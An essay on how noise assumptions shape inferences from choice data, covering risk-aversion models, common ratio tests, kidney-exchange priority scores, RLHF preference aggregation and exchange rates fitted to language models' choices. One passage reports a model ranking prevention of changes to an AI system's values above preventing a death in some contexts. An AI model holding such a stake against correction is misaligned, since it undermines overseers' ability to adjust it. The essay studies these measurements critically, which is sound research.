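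Wilcox tried to repair the model by letting some people be more precise than others, using data from John Hey, whose 53 subjects each made 500 choices between lotteries that paid up to £150. Subjects with higher coefficients of risk aversion also had higher estimated precision, in a remarkably regular pattern. The increase in precision was just large enough to offset the shrinking utility differences, so greater risk aversion went with safer choices throughout Hey's experiment. But it would be too small for lotteries that paid £100, £150 or £200, where the utility differences shrink faster than the precision grows. The apparent precision of the risk-averse subjects may therefore largely be an artefact of the unit of utility.

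His own solution, contextual utility, divides the gap by the utility difference between the best and worst outcomes in the pair:

P(safe) = F(λ × (V(safe) − V(risky)) / (u(best) − u(worst))).

Here V is the expected utility of a lottery and λ is the scale parameter. The unit of utility cancels. Wilcox took the idea from perception experiments, in which people confuse two tones more often when the full set covers a wider range. He assumes that the noise in evaluating lotteries likewise grows with the range of possible utilities. Under this assumption, the probability of choosing the gamble in the example with $5 and $60 falls steadily as the coefficient rises.

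Wilcox proves this for pairs with three possible outcomes in which both lotteries have the same average payout and one is riskier. Apesteguia and Ballester object that the result can fail with more than three outcomes. They put the noise on the coefficient instead, so that a person with an average coefficient of 1 might act on 0.6 in one question and 1.3 in the next. The person chooses the gamble when the coefficient falls below the point of indifference, which is 0.19 in the example, so raising the average always lowers the probability of choosing it. This model is a special case of random expected utility, since every draw of the coefficient gives an expected utility function.

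The two solutions make different predictions for the common ratio problem. The best and worst outcomes in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment are 4,000 pounds and nothing in both questions, so contextual utility divides both utility gaps by the same number and still predicts that the share choosing the safer lottery will move towards 50%. A random coefficient predicts the same share in both questions. A researcher can therefore fix the problem in risk-aversion estimates without settling whether noise explains the common ratio effect.

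Wilcox compared the models on an experiment by Hey and Chris Orme, in which 80 people chose between lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. He fitted each model to choices with prizes of £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, then used it to predict the same people's choices with prizes of £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test because people chose the safer lottery 76% of the time in the questions used for fitting but only 38% of the time in those used for prediction. Contextual utility predicted significantly better than additive noise and random preferences. When he fitted the models to all three sets of prizes, it still performed better, but the difference was not statistically convincing.

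He also replaced expected utility with rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people can overweight or underweight probabilities. With contextual noise, this improved the log-likelihood by 107 when he fitted all three sets, but by only 21 in the prediction test. Replacing additive with contextual noise improved the log-likelihood in the prediction test by as much as 113. In this experiment, the choice of noise model affected prediction more than the choice of utility theory did, although most research on risky choice has concentrated on the theory.

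### Replacing choices with valuations

Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that if noise alone can produce a common ratio effect, decades of experiments may have misread the effect as a violation of expected utility theory. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tested this possibility in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) by asking people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them.

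In their method, a person first states what sure sum would be as good as, say, an 80% chance of $30, and then what prize would make a 40% chance of winning it as good as a 32% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory the two answers should be equal, because each should have 0.8 times the utility of $30. A higher second answer indicates what the researchers call a common ratio preference, which is a real violation of the theory rather than a pattern that noise could produce.

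Suppose a person values both lotteries at $24, with normal errors whose standard deviation is $2 in the first question and $4 in the second. If the prize is $26, the person takes the safer option 84% of the time in the first question and 69% in the second. If the prize is $22, the pattern reverses, and the shares are 16% and 31%. McGranaghan and colleagues prove that such differences arise whenever the prize differs from the person's valuation and the two questions have different amounts of noise. Earlier experimenters mostly chose prizes at which the majority would take the safer option. At those prizes, wider errors in the second question produce the common ratio effect. The average of many valuations is $24 in both questions, however wide the errors.

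In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference in people's valuations of lotteries. The same participants also made paired choices, which the researchers used to show how noise can produce a common ratio effect in people whose valuations show no sign of such a preference. Individual differences in the valuations predicted who would show the effect in choices, so the valuations carried some information. The method's strength is that each person names their own point of indifference. Offering everyone the same prizes cannot make each person indifferent, because people differ in how much risk they tolerate.

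Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations also need assumptions about noise. Additive noise applies to utility, and errors that average zero in dollars need not average zero in utility. If a person's utility is the square root of the amount, an 80% chance of $30 has an expected utility of 4.38, equivalent to $19.20 for certain. With equally likely errors in utility of +0.4 and −0.4, the person states $22.87 or $15.86, an average of $19.36. In the second question, dividing by the 40% winning probability turns the same errors into +1 and −1, so the person states $28.96 or $11.44, an average of $20.20. The average valuations differ by 84 cents even though the person obeys expected utility theory.

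The bias in this example makes the second valuation higher, as a real common ratio preference would, so it cannot explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic preference. If their participants were risk-averse and had this kind of noise, a null result would even suggest a slight preference in the opposite direction. Other patterns of noise could hide a real preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that for any pair of positive average valuations, some degree of risk aversion and some symmetric noise will produce that pair. But the proof allows very large errors and extreme risk aversion, and some of the averages it permits exceed $30, the most the lottery can pay, so actual participants are unlikely to produce the whole range.

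McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge that averages can be misleading when noise passes through a curved utility function. They also use a sign test, which asks whether the second valuation exceeds the first more than half the time. The curvature of utility doesn't affect this test because it doesn't change which valuation is higher. If errors are symmetric and independent, the test is fair even under additive noise, but correlated errors can bias it. Suppose errors of −$1, $0 and +$1 in the first question always come with errors of $0, +$1 and −$1, respectively, in the second. Each question has the same symmetric errors, but the second valuation is higher in two cases out of three. This correlation is peculiar, and McGranaghan and colleagues assume a form of symmetry that excludes it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid find that the sign test can also fail when people misjudge probabilities at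 random.

### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid instead propose returning to choices but asking only which option people choose more than half the time. Under this definition, there is a common ratio effect if the majority chooses A over B and D over C, but a fall from 88% to 62% does not count because both figures are above half. Kahneman and Tversky described their result in these terms, and T. Parker Ballinger and Wilcox used the same definition in 1997.

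The majority-choice test uses only which option is chosen more often in each question. Under additive noise, a person chooses A more than half the time exactly when A has the higher expected utility, and multiplying the gap in expected utility by 0.25 doesn't change its sign. The test still works when the amount of noise differs between the two questions, as it can under contextual utility. It also works under random expected utility, because the two shares are equal. The test mainly requires that errors favour neither option. For example, if people systematically overestimate small probabilities, the test can find a common ratio effect, but such people do not obey expected utility theory in the ordinary sense.

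A 2023 review by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues covered 143 studies with almost 15,000 participants. It found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78% of the studies. By the majority-choice test, 41% of the studies show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, the same test shows the common ratio effect in 10% of cases and the reverse in another 10%.

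These percentages count observed majorities, so a 51% majority counts as much as an 80% one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also report a version that allows for sampling error. In it, the figure for the common ratio effect rises to 51% and the figure for the reverse falls to 6%. This version counts the effect more readily, because it includes studies in which slightly less than half the participants chose A if the true share could plausibly have been half or more.

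The test has a more serious weakness when a study pools many people. Suppose everyone obeys expected utility theory with additive logistic noise, but 60% of participants prefer A to B by a utility gap of 2 and the other 40% prefer B by a gap of 8. In the first question, 88% of the first group and almost nobody in the second choose A, which makes 53% overall. In the second question, the gaps shrink to 0.5 and 2, so 62% of the first group and 12% of the second choose C, or 42% overall. The majority choice reverses even though no participant's preferences change. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that pooled choices are informative only if the participants share some preferences.

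With additive logistic noise and winning probabilities reduced to a quarter, C's share must be at least about 70% of A's in any mixture of people who obey expected utility theory. If 80% choose A, for example, at least about 56% must choose C. Kahneman and Tversky's 35% is far below that, so neither additive logistic noise nor random expected utility can reconcile their result with the theory. Studies in which the shares choosing A and C are just above and just below 50% are much weaker evidence against the theory.

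McGranaghan and colleagues allow for more general noise. They suppose that some people prefer A and C while the rest prefer B and D, and require only that everyone choose their preferred option at least half the time. Most of the 143 studies are then compatible with expected utility theory. This standard is very permissive, because a common ratio effect counts against the theory only if A's share exceeds C's by more than 50 percentage points. Kahneman and Tversky's shares differ by 45 points, so they are compatible with the theory. But these shares are possible only if the people who prefer B and D choose their preferred option more often in the second question than in the first. Additive noise implies the opposite, since the smaller gaps in expected utility in the second question should make everyone less consistent.

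Echenique and Tserenjigmid illustrate the drawback of this permissiveness by simulating choices under prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility theory, in which people overweight small probabilities. The simulated person prefers $12 for certain to a 50% chance of $30, but a 10% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $12. With 100 noisy choices per question, the permissive standard detected this violation of expected utility theory in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority-choice test detected it in 9,727. The majority-choice test can therefore detect a real effect in one person, or in people with the same preferences, but the simulation doesn't address the false positives that a mixture of different people can cause.

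### Where experimenters look for the effect

Part of the disagreement concerns the choice of questions. Earlier studies mostly used a sure sum between 75% and 100% of the risky lottery's average payout, while McGranaghan and colleagues covered a wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a person who follows prospect theory without noise would choose in 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 (10.5%) produced a common ratio effect, and in all of them the sure sum was between 80% and 120% of the average payout. In most of the others, one option was so much better that the person would choose it both before and after the chances of winning were scaled down.

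The calculation could explain why the effect appears in only 10% of the 2024 choices. It does not explain why the reverse effect is equally common in those choices, since the simulated person never showed it. It also does not explain the valuations, because people who have a common ratio preference should reveal it over a wide range of prizes when they name their own point of indifference.

Later work by the same team suggests that the answer depends on the probabilities and prizes. A seminar abstract published by Caltech reports "small but significant" common ratio preferences. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), in a version from February 2026, states that most alternatives to expected utility theory treat the effect as a general feature of people's preferences. It instead reports regularities across probabilities and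 prizes that none of the leading alternatives explains.

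## Kidney patient priorities: disagreement fitted as noise

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that treats the most patients. Several sets often tie, so somebody has to decide which patients to favour. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to break these ties using moral judgments from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online.

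Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 workers which patient characteristics should count. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 workers then compared eight fictional patients who differed in these respects. Each worker saw all 28 pairs once and chose which patient in each should receive the only available kidney. Freedman and colleagues pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to them.

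| Patient | Comparisons won | Strength | Logarithm of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1 | 0 |
| Age 30, rarely drinks, had skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| Age 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | −2.27 |
| Age 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| Age 30, drinks heavily, had skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 | −3.33 |
| Age 70, rarely drinks, had skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 | −3.73 |
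| Age 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | −4.48 |
| Age 70, drinks heavily, had skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 | −5.89 |

The adapted algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total strength among those that reach that number. Freedman and colleagues chose not to use the strengths to decide between, for example, two patients of one kind and three of another, because no worker had answered such a question.

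Even with the number of patients fixed, the spacing of the scores can matter. Suppose the algorithm can choose either the top and bottom patients in the table or two patients like the second. The top and bottom patients have the higher total if the strengths are added (1.003 against 0.473), but the other two have the higher total if the logarithms of the strengths are added (−2.89 against −5.89). Both scales reproduce the workers' choices equally well.

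Such ties seem to have mattered little in practice. In simulations of five years of matching, the original algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every kind, while the adapted one matched the highest-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Freedman and colleagues then replaced the strengths with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed, so their algorithm needed little more than an ordinal scale.

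### Wavering and disagreement

The fitted strengths imply that 66% of choices favour the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over the 30-year-old who drinks heavily and had cancer, a gap of 0.67 on the logarithmic scale. A gap fitted to pooled choices can arise because individual workers wavered or because they disagreed with one another. If they disagreed, the gap reflects only the size of the majority.

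In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers by asking them to make the same kidney choices up to 20 times over two weeks. In one pair, 63% of all answers favoured the same patient, but on average each person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If each person had chosen that patient with a 63% probability every time, they would have given their usual answer only about 65% of the time. The published averages and standard deviations for the three disputed pairs imply that 40% to 50% of the variance in the answers comes from people changing their own answers, and the rest from lasting disagreement between people.

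In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people, who changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. People were less consistent when a Bradley-Terry model of their other answers placed the two patients close together, as a Fechnerian model of each person predicts. But some participants considered fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Treating all inconsistency as noise would make such a change of mind look like a weak preference.

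### How noise reveals the strength of preferences

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B to A by 10, and the units are comparable between people. On average, B is better by 3.4 units, because 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. If nobody errs, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by 0.41.

With logistic noise of scale 1 added to each person's choices, those who prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B almost always choose B. A wins 0.6 × 0.73, or about 44%, of the comparisons, and the fitted gap becomes −0.25. The model now ranks B first, in agreement with average utility, because the majority's inconsistent choices reveal that its preference is weak.

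The fitted gap is still too small by a factor of 14. If the minority preferred B by 5 units instead of 10, the average would shrink from −3.4 to −1.4, but the fitted gap would only move from −0.25 to −0.24. A person with a preference of 5 already chooses B 99.3% of the time, so a stronger preference can add almost nothing to B's share. Pooling compresses strong preferences much more than weak ones because it averages these percentages before the model converts them into a gap.

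The table varies the amount of noise and leaves everyone's preferences the same. It assumes that the researcher knows the scale of the noise and can convert the fitted gap back into units of utility.

| Scale of the noise | Choices for A | Fitted gap between A and B | True average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | −3.1 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 36% | −1.7 | −3.4 |
| 1 | 44% | −0.25 | −3.4 |
| 0.5 | 53% | +0.06 | −3.4 |
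| No noise | 60% | Positive, size unknown | −3.4 |

More careful judges thus produce a worse scale. When the noise is large compared with the preferences, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so averaging the percentages gives nearly the same scale as averaging the utilities. With little noise, the curve is close to a step, so each person's percentages record which option they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it.

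This assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy. If the 60% preferred A by 10 units but answered with ten times as much noise as the others, they would still choose A 73% of the time. The fitted gap would again be −0.25, although A would be better by 2 units on average. We therefore can't tell from the pooled answers whether the majority prefers A only slightly or prefers it strongly but answers more noisily.

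### Which social-choice conditions survive pooling

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the kidney study as their main illustration. They call it a leap of faith to treat a group as one judge with imprecise perception. They therefore evaluate the maximum-likelihood scale as if it were a voting rule, asking which standard conditions from social choice theory its ranking satisfies.

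Pareto efficiency holds for every strictly increasing link. If A beats B more often than not, and also wins more and loses less than B against every other option, then A cannot score below B. If B scored higher, swapping the two scores would improve the fit. A wrong link therefore still gives the right ranking when all the choices come from a single Fechnerian scale, people compare every pair equally often, and the sample is large.

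Monotonicity also holds for a broad class of models, meaning that an additional answer in favour of A over B never lowers A relative to any other option and never raises B. The proof requires a differentiable link whose logarithm is concave, as it is for the normal and logistic links but not for the Cauchy.

The ranking can still contradict the majority. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats B and C by 3 answers to 2 each, and B beats C by 10 to 1. Majorities favour the order A, B, C without any cycle, but the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, with scores of 0 for A, 0.32 for B and −1.26 for C. No set of scores fits all three results well. Ranking B first makes the fit to A's two narrow wins slightly worse but allows a better fit to B's lopsided one. The same conflict can arise under any differentiable, strictly increasing link whose logarithm is strictly concave.

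When Noothigattu and colleagues drew three-option datasets at random from all those with a consistent majority order, the Bradley-Terry model contradicted that order in 16.6% of them and the Thurstone model in 17.8%. These percentages do not estimate how often such contradictions occur in practice, because real surveys may not resemble random datasets. Noothigattu and colleagues do not consider the contradictions a flaw, because they reflect a strong preference between one pair of options outweighing a narrow majority in another.

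The two percentages differ because the link can now affect the ranking itself. Suppose people compare each pair 100 times. A beats B 60 times and C 75 times, and B beats C 94 times. A Bradley-Terry model ranks A narrowly first, but a Thurstone model ranks B first. No Fechnerian model could have produced these results exactly, because if A usually beats B, A should also beat C at least as often as B does. Disagreement between people can easily produce them.

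### Borda counts

Developers training language models commonly fit a Bradley-Terry model to judgments from many people and use its scores as the target. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, if every pair is equally likely to come up, these scores rank the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others.

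This is because, with a logistic link, the best-fitting model predicts the same number of wins for each option as that option actually had. For instance, the kidney strengths imply that the 30-year-old who had cancer wins 77% of comparisons on average, as in the data. Sorting the eight patients by wins gives the same order without fitting a model. A Thurstone model gives lopsided results more weight, which is why it put B first in the last example.

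This difference also affects whether the models satisfy separability, the condition that if two groups both rank A above B, their combined answers should too. Noothigattu and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models can both violate it. When people compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry satisfies it, because its order depends only on total wins, and an option with more wins in both groups also has more in total. The Thurstone model still violates it in about 1.5% of random pairs of three-option datasets.

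Even when nobody makes errors, Borda counts partly reflect how strongly people feel, because they depend on how many other options each person ranks between two given ones. Suppose 60% of people rank four options A, B, C, D and 40% rank them B, C, D, A. If the survey includes only A and B, A wins 60% to 40%. If it includes all four, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 80%, so B comes first. This change is sensible if C and D are real alternatives that the minority prefers to A, but arbitrary if they are near-copies of B that somebody happened to include.

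Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the Borda order matches average utility if, broadly, people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Their example of a failure is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers without information about grants for poor students, while a minority badly needs that information. The fitted scores give the minority's need too little weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

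They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from the answers of people who never err. In the 60/40 example without noise, if the minority preferred B by 0.1 instead of 10, the answers would be the same but A would be better on average.

### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) obtain more favourable results by assuming that individuals do err. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses x over y with probability F(β(u(x) − u(y))), where F is logistic. A higher β means less noise, and β is the same for everyone. They measure a method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the option the method selects, given unlimited data.

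If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Choosing the option with the highest Bradley-Terry score guarantees a distortion of at most D².

| β | Choices for an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for every method | Upper bound for Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
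| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The lower bound comes from a population much like the one in the 60/40 example. With β = 5, suppose about 2.5% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's near-certain votes for A balance the majority's almost random votes against it, so votes split evenly on every pair. The answers therefore don't distinguish A from the other options, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

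These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues also show that the worst-case distortion of Bradley-Terry scores is higher than the lower bound and grows at least in proportion to β. The maximal lotteries rule, which chooses a random mixture of options such that no single option beats the mixture on average, attains the lower bound.

The difference widens when developers limit how far training may move a language model from its starting point. The distortion of Bradley-Terry scores can then grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an option that the limit rules out, because the scores fit those comparisons well but fit the remaining options less well. Nash learning from human feedback, which extends maximal lotteries to this setting, still attains the lower bound.

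A different remedy is to change the fit itself by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that this can make the ranking respect consistent majorities. Whether that is an improvement depends on the goal. In the 60/40 example with no noise, respecting the majority means choosing A, which is worse by 3.4 units on average.

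### Using several answers from each person

Each worker in the kidney study answered 28 related questions, which provided more information than the pooled fit used. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), fitted the same answers with a model in which each person has their own weights for age, drinking and cancer. The weights follow a normal distribution across people, and each choice also contains logistic noise. Under this model, someone who always favours younger patients counts as holding a firm view, while someone who only sometimes favours them counts as noisier or less concerned about age.

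The revised algorithm draws a new set of weights from the distribution for each patient-donor pair that enters the exchange, rather than using one scale throughout. In simulations, the patients it selected had a median rank of 3.24 out of 8 in the sampled preference orders, compared with 3.66 for the pooled scores and 4.06 for equal weights. This comparison favours the revised algorithm by design, because patients are ranked by the same sampled preferences that the algorithm uses to choose them. Separating noise from disagreement here also depends on assuming that the weights are normally distributed and that the three characteristics contribute independently.

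*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes estimating average utility from both people's choices and how long they take to answer. It uses a standard psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster answers. Boerstler and colleagues found a compatible pattern in which participants took longer on the disputed kidney questions and less consistent participants answered more slowly. But the method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which amounts to assuming the same level of noise, so a cautious person's slow answers would be misread as weak preferences.

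## Exchange rates inferred from the choices of language models

A language model can answer the same question many times, so a researcher can measure how consistently it chooses without pooling answers from different people. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models, fitted a Thurstone model to each one's choices, and then derived exchange rates between goods. In the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life is worth roughly 10 American lives. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, used a similar method and summarised the earlier paper's finding as Nigerian lives being worth roughly 20 times as much as American ones.

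### How the researchers built the scale

The main set contained 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question presented two of them and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B".

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random selection, fitted the scale, and then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. They ended with 8,965 pairs and collected 20 answers to each, 10 in each order. Favouring close pairs reduces the error from using the wrong link, because the normal and logistic links differ mainly when the gap in utility is large.

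On average, GPT-4o chose its preferred outcome in a pair 90.3% of the time, so many pairs must have been lopsided. Twenty answers per pair are too few to measure such strong preferences well. An outcome with a 90% chance of being chosen each time would win all 20 comparisons 12% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would do so 82% of the time.

Their version of the Thurstone model gives each outcome x its own mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), with independent noise:

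P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 500 outcomes, the model has 1,000 parameters.

The way language models choose answers also supports a logistic link. To produce a one-letter answer, a model computes a score for "A" and a score for "B", then draws one at random. The probability of drawing "A" is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. The logistic link would be exactly right for each order of the options if that difference always equalled the difference between the options' utilities, but this isn't guaranteed.

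In 92.0% of held-out pairs, the fitted means correctly predicted which outcome GPT-4o chose more often, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o's choices follow a consistent order, but it does not test the spacing between the means, because the prediction depends only on which mean is higher.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test that does depend on the spacing. They fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under expected utility theory, that lottery's utility is halfway between those of its two outcomes, and a different link that stretched the scale unevenly would move it off the midpoint. The average deviation from expected utility theory was smaller in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues report the test only for the normal link, so it doesn't show whether another link would give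 smaller deviations.

### Observed indifference and fitted curves

In one example from the paper, an exchange rate can be found from ordinal information alone, without fitting a scale. GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over a car, whichever option came first. Between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, so each option won half the time. An even split implies equal utilities whatever the link function or the variances, so the car is worth about $3,000.

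The paper's estimates of how models discount future money are close to this kind. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They used a logistic curve to estimate the multiple at which a model switched to the delayed amount, but where a model did switch, the curve was only needed to interpolate between two of the multiples offered.

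They derived the exchange rates between lives differently. For each good X, they took the fitted utilities of several quantities N and drew a logarithmic curve through them:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

They then looked for quantities of the two goods that had the same utility on their respective curves. If the two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is the same at every quantity. Otherwise it varies. For instance, if utility rose 1.25 times as fast with the logarithm of Japanese lives as with the logarithm of American lives, one Japanese life could equal 10 American lives, and 100 Japanese lives would then equal about 3,200 American lives.

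A small example shows how much the exchange rate can depend on the utility curve and the link function. Suppose a model chooses to save 10 goats rather than 1 goat 75% of the time, and a cow rather than 10 goats 95% of the time. The table gives the number of goats worth one cow under three curves for the utility of goats, assuming equal variances for all outcomes.

| Link | Logarithm | Square root | Straight line |
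|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,700 | 71 | 32 |
| Logistic | 4,800 | 80 | 34 |
| Cauchy | 21 million | 283 | 67 |

All nine combinations reproduce the two percentages exactly. The choices alone show only that a cow is worth more than 10 goats. The logarithmic curve is especially sensitive to the link because each additional unit of utility multiplies the number of goats.

Offering the model more goats would determine the exchange rate or limit it to a range. If the model chose 60 goats as often as the cow, the rate would be 60 under any link and any curve. If it usually chose the cow over 50 goats but 100 goats over the cow, the rate would be between 50 and 100, and the link and the curve could affect only where in that range it fell.

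The published exchange rates come from fitted curves, so they depend on the normal link, the estimated variances and the logarithm. How strongly they depend on these varies with the quantities compared, which the paper does not list. The rate of 10 American lives to one Japanese life may lie within the range of those quantities, and choices on either side of it would then limit the error. The most extreme rates between the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems are less likely to lie within the range, because a researcher can observe indifference at a ratio of 100,000 to 1 only by offering quantities that far apart. Mazeika and colleagues plot these rates on an axis that covers eight orders of magnitude.

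Mazeika and colleagues excluded goods whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. A good can therefore be included with a typical error of 0.22 in utility. If multiplying the number of lives by ten raised utility by 0.5, an error of that size would correspond to a factor of 2.8 in the number of lives.

### When some outcomes are noisier than others

As in Thurstone's original model, the same choice share implies a larger gap when the outcomes are noisier. A share of 75% corresponds to a gap of 0.95 if both standard deviations are 1, but 2.9 if both are 3.

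The variances also allow patterns that no Fechnerian model can produce. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 3. A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. In a Fechnerian model, A would have to beat C at least 99% of the time.

A researcher can estimate the variances because each outcome in the main experiment appears in about 36 pairs, and an outcome with a larger variance has less lopsided results against all the others. But the estimates depend on the noise being normal. If the true noise has heavier tails, outcomes near the ends of the scale will lose to much worse ones or beat much better ones more often than they would under normal noise, and the fitted model may give them larger variances as a result.

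In the goat example, if the cow's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the same 95% puts the cow further above the 10 goats. Under the normal link and the logarithmic curve, the cow's value then rises from 2,700 goats to 72,000. An observed point of indifference would not change.

### Answer order

When a model had no strong preference, its answer often depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference under a forced choice, and average over both orders so that it counts as an even split. They support this by showing that averaging helps the fitted utilities predict held-out pairs more accurately.

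The same improvement would occur if the models had weak preferences and a stronger habit of choosing one letter, since averaging also cancels a habit. The two explanations affect the scale differently. Suppose the habit adds 3 units to whichever option comes first, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1. Over both orders, an outcome that is better by 2 units then wins 58% of the time, and one that is better by 4 units wins 92%. The normal link converts these shares to gaps of 0.20 and 1.41, so the second gap appears seven times as large as the first instead of twice as large.

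The model still chooses each of two equally valued outcomes half the time, so the habit of answering "A" does not shift the point of indifference. But it makes that point harder to find, because the share stays close to 50% over a range of differences in value. GPT-4o might have answered "A" in both orders for many sums around $3,000, so its choices show only that the car is worth between $1,000 and $10,000.

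### Wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities changed when they translated the questions, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options or placed the question after a long software task. The mean utilities correlated strongly across these versions, but such a correlation can stay high even when exchange rates change greatly. The utilities run from about −3 to 3. If multiplying the number of lives by ten raised utility by 0.5, lowering the utilities of one country's lives by 0.5 would change its exchange rate tenfold but would hardly affect a correlation across hundreds of outcomes.

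The question is also ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt sets no common baseline, so a model that assumed cancer had already been cured might give little value to news of a cure. News that 10 Americans have been saved from a disease leaves open what happens to the Japanese patients in the other option, and it implies that the Americans were ill. The choice may then reflect how good each piece of news is rather than how much each life is worth. In one rerun of the released code, stating in the prompt what happened to both groups lowered GPT-4o's rate from about six American lives per Japanese life to fewer than two.

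In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between the same outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models compared every pair of 50 outcomes and could reason briefly before answering.

The order of the outcomes was similar in all contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing a change to an AI system's values ranked above preventing a single death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two regions when it was a video script, and in none in the other contexts. Findings about order alone can therefore also depend on the context.

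The sizes of the differences changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one context was 2.47 times as high as in another. Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero, so this figure isn't comparable with an exchange rate given as American lives per Japanese life. If utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, doubling the utility can take far more than twice as many lives.

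Such a ratio also becomes unstable when the outcome in the denominator is almost as good as no change, which may explain why the rates for 5% of pairs varied by a factor of about 38 or more. Sampling error adds to the variation, since the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect. A separate experiment with Llama-3.3-70B suggests that context has an effect beyond this noise. Changing the context significantly altered the model's preferences between countries in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

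### Replications with the same noise model

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure for several models and kinds of outcome. It also checks whether the fitted utilities rise with the number saved from a single group (a country, religion or animal species). They almost always do, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. This supports the ordinal part of the method. However, the rank correlation would be just as high if utility rose with the square root of the number saved, and the exchange rates could then be very different.

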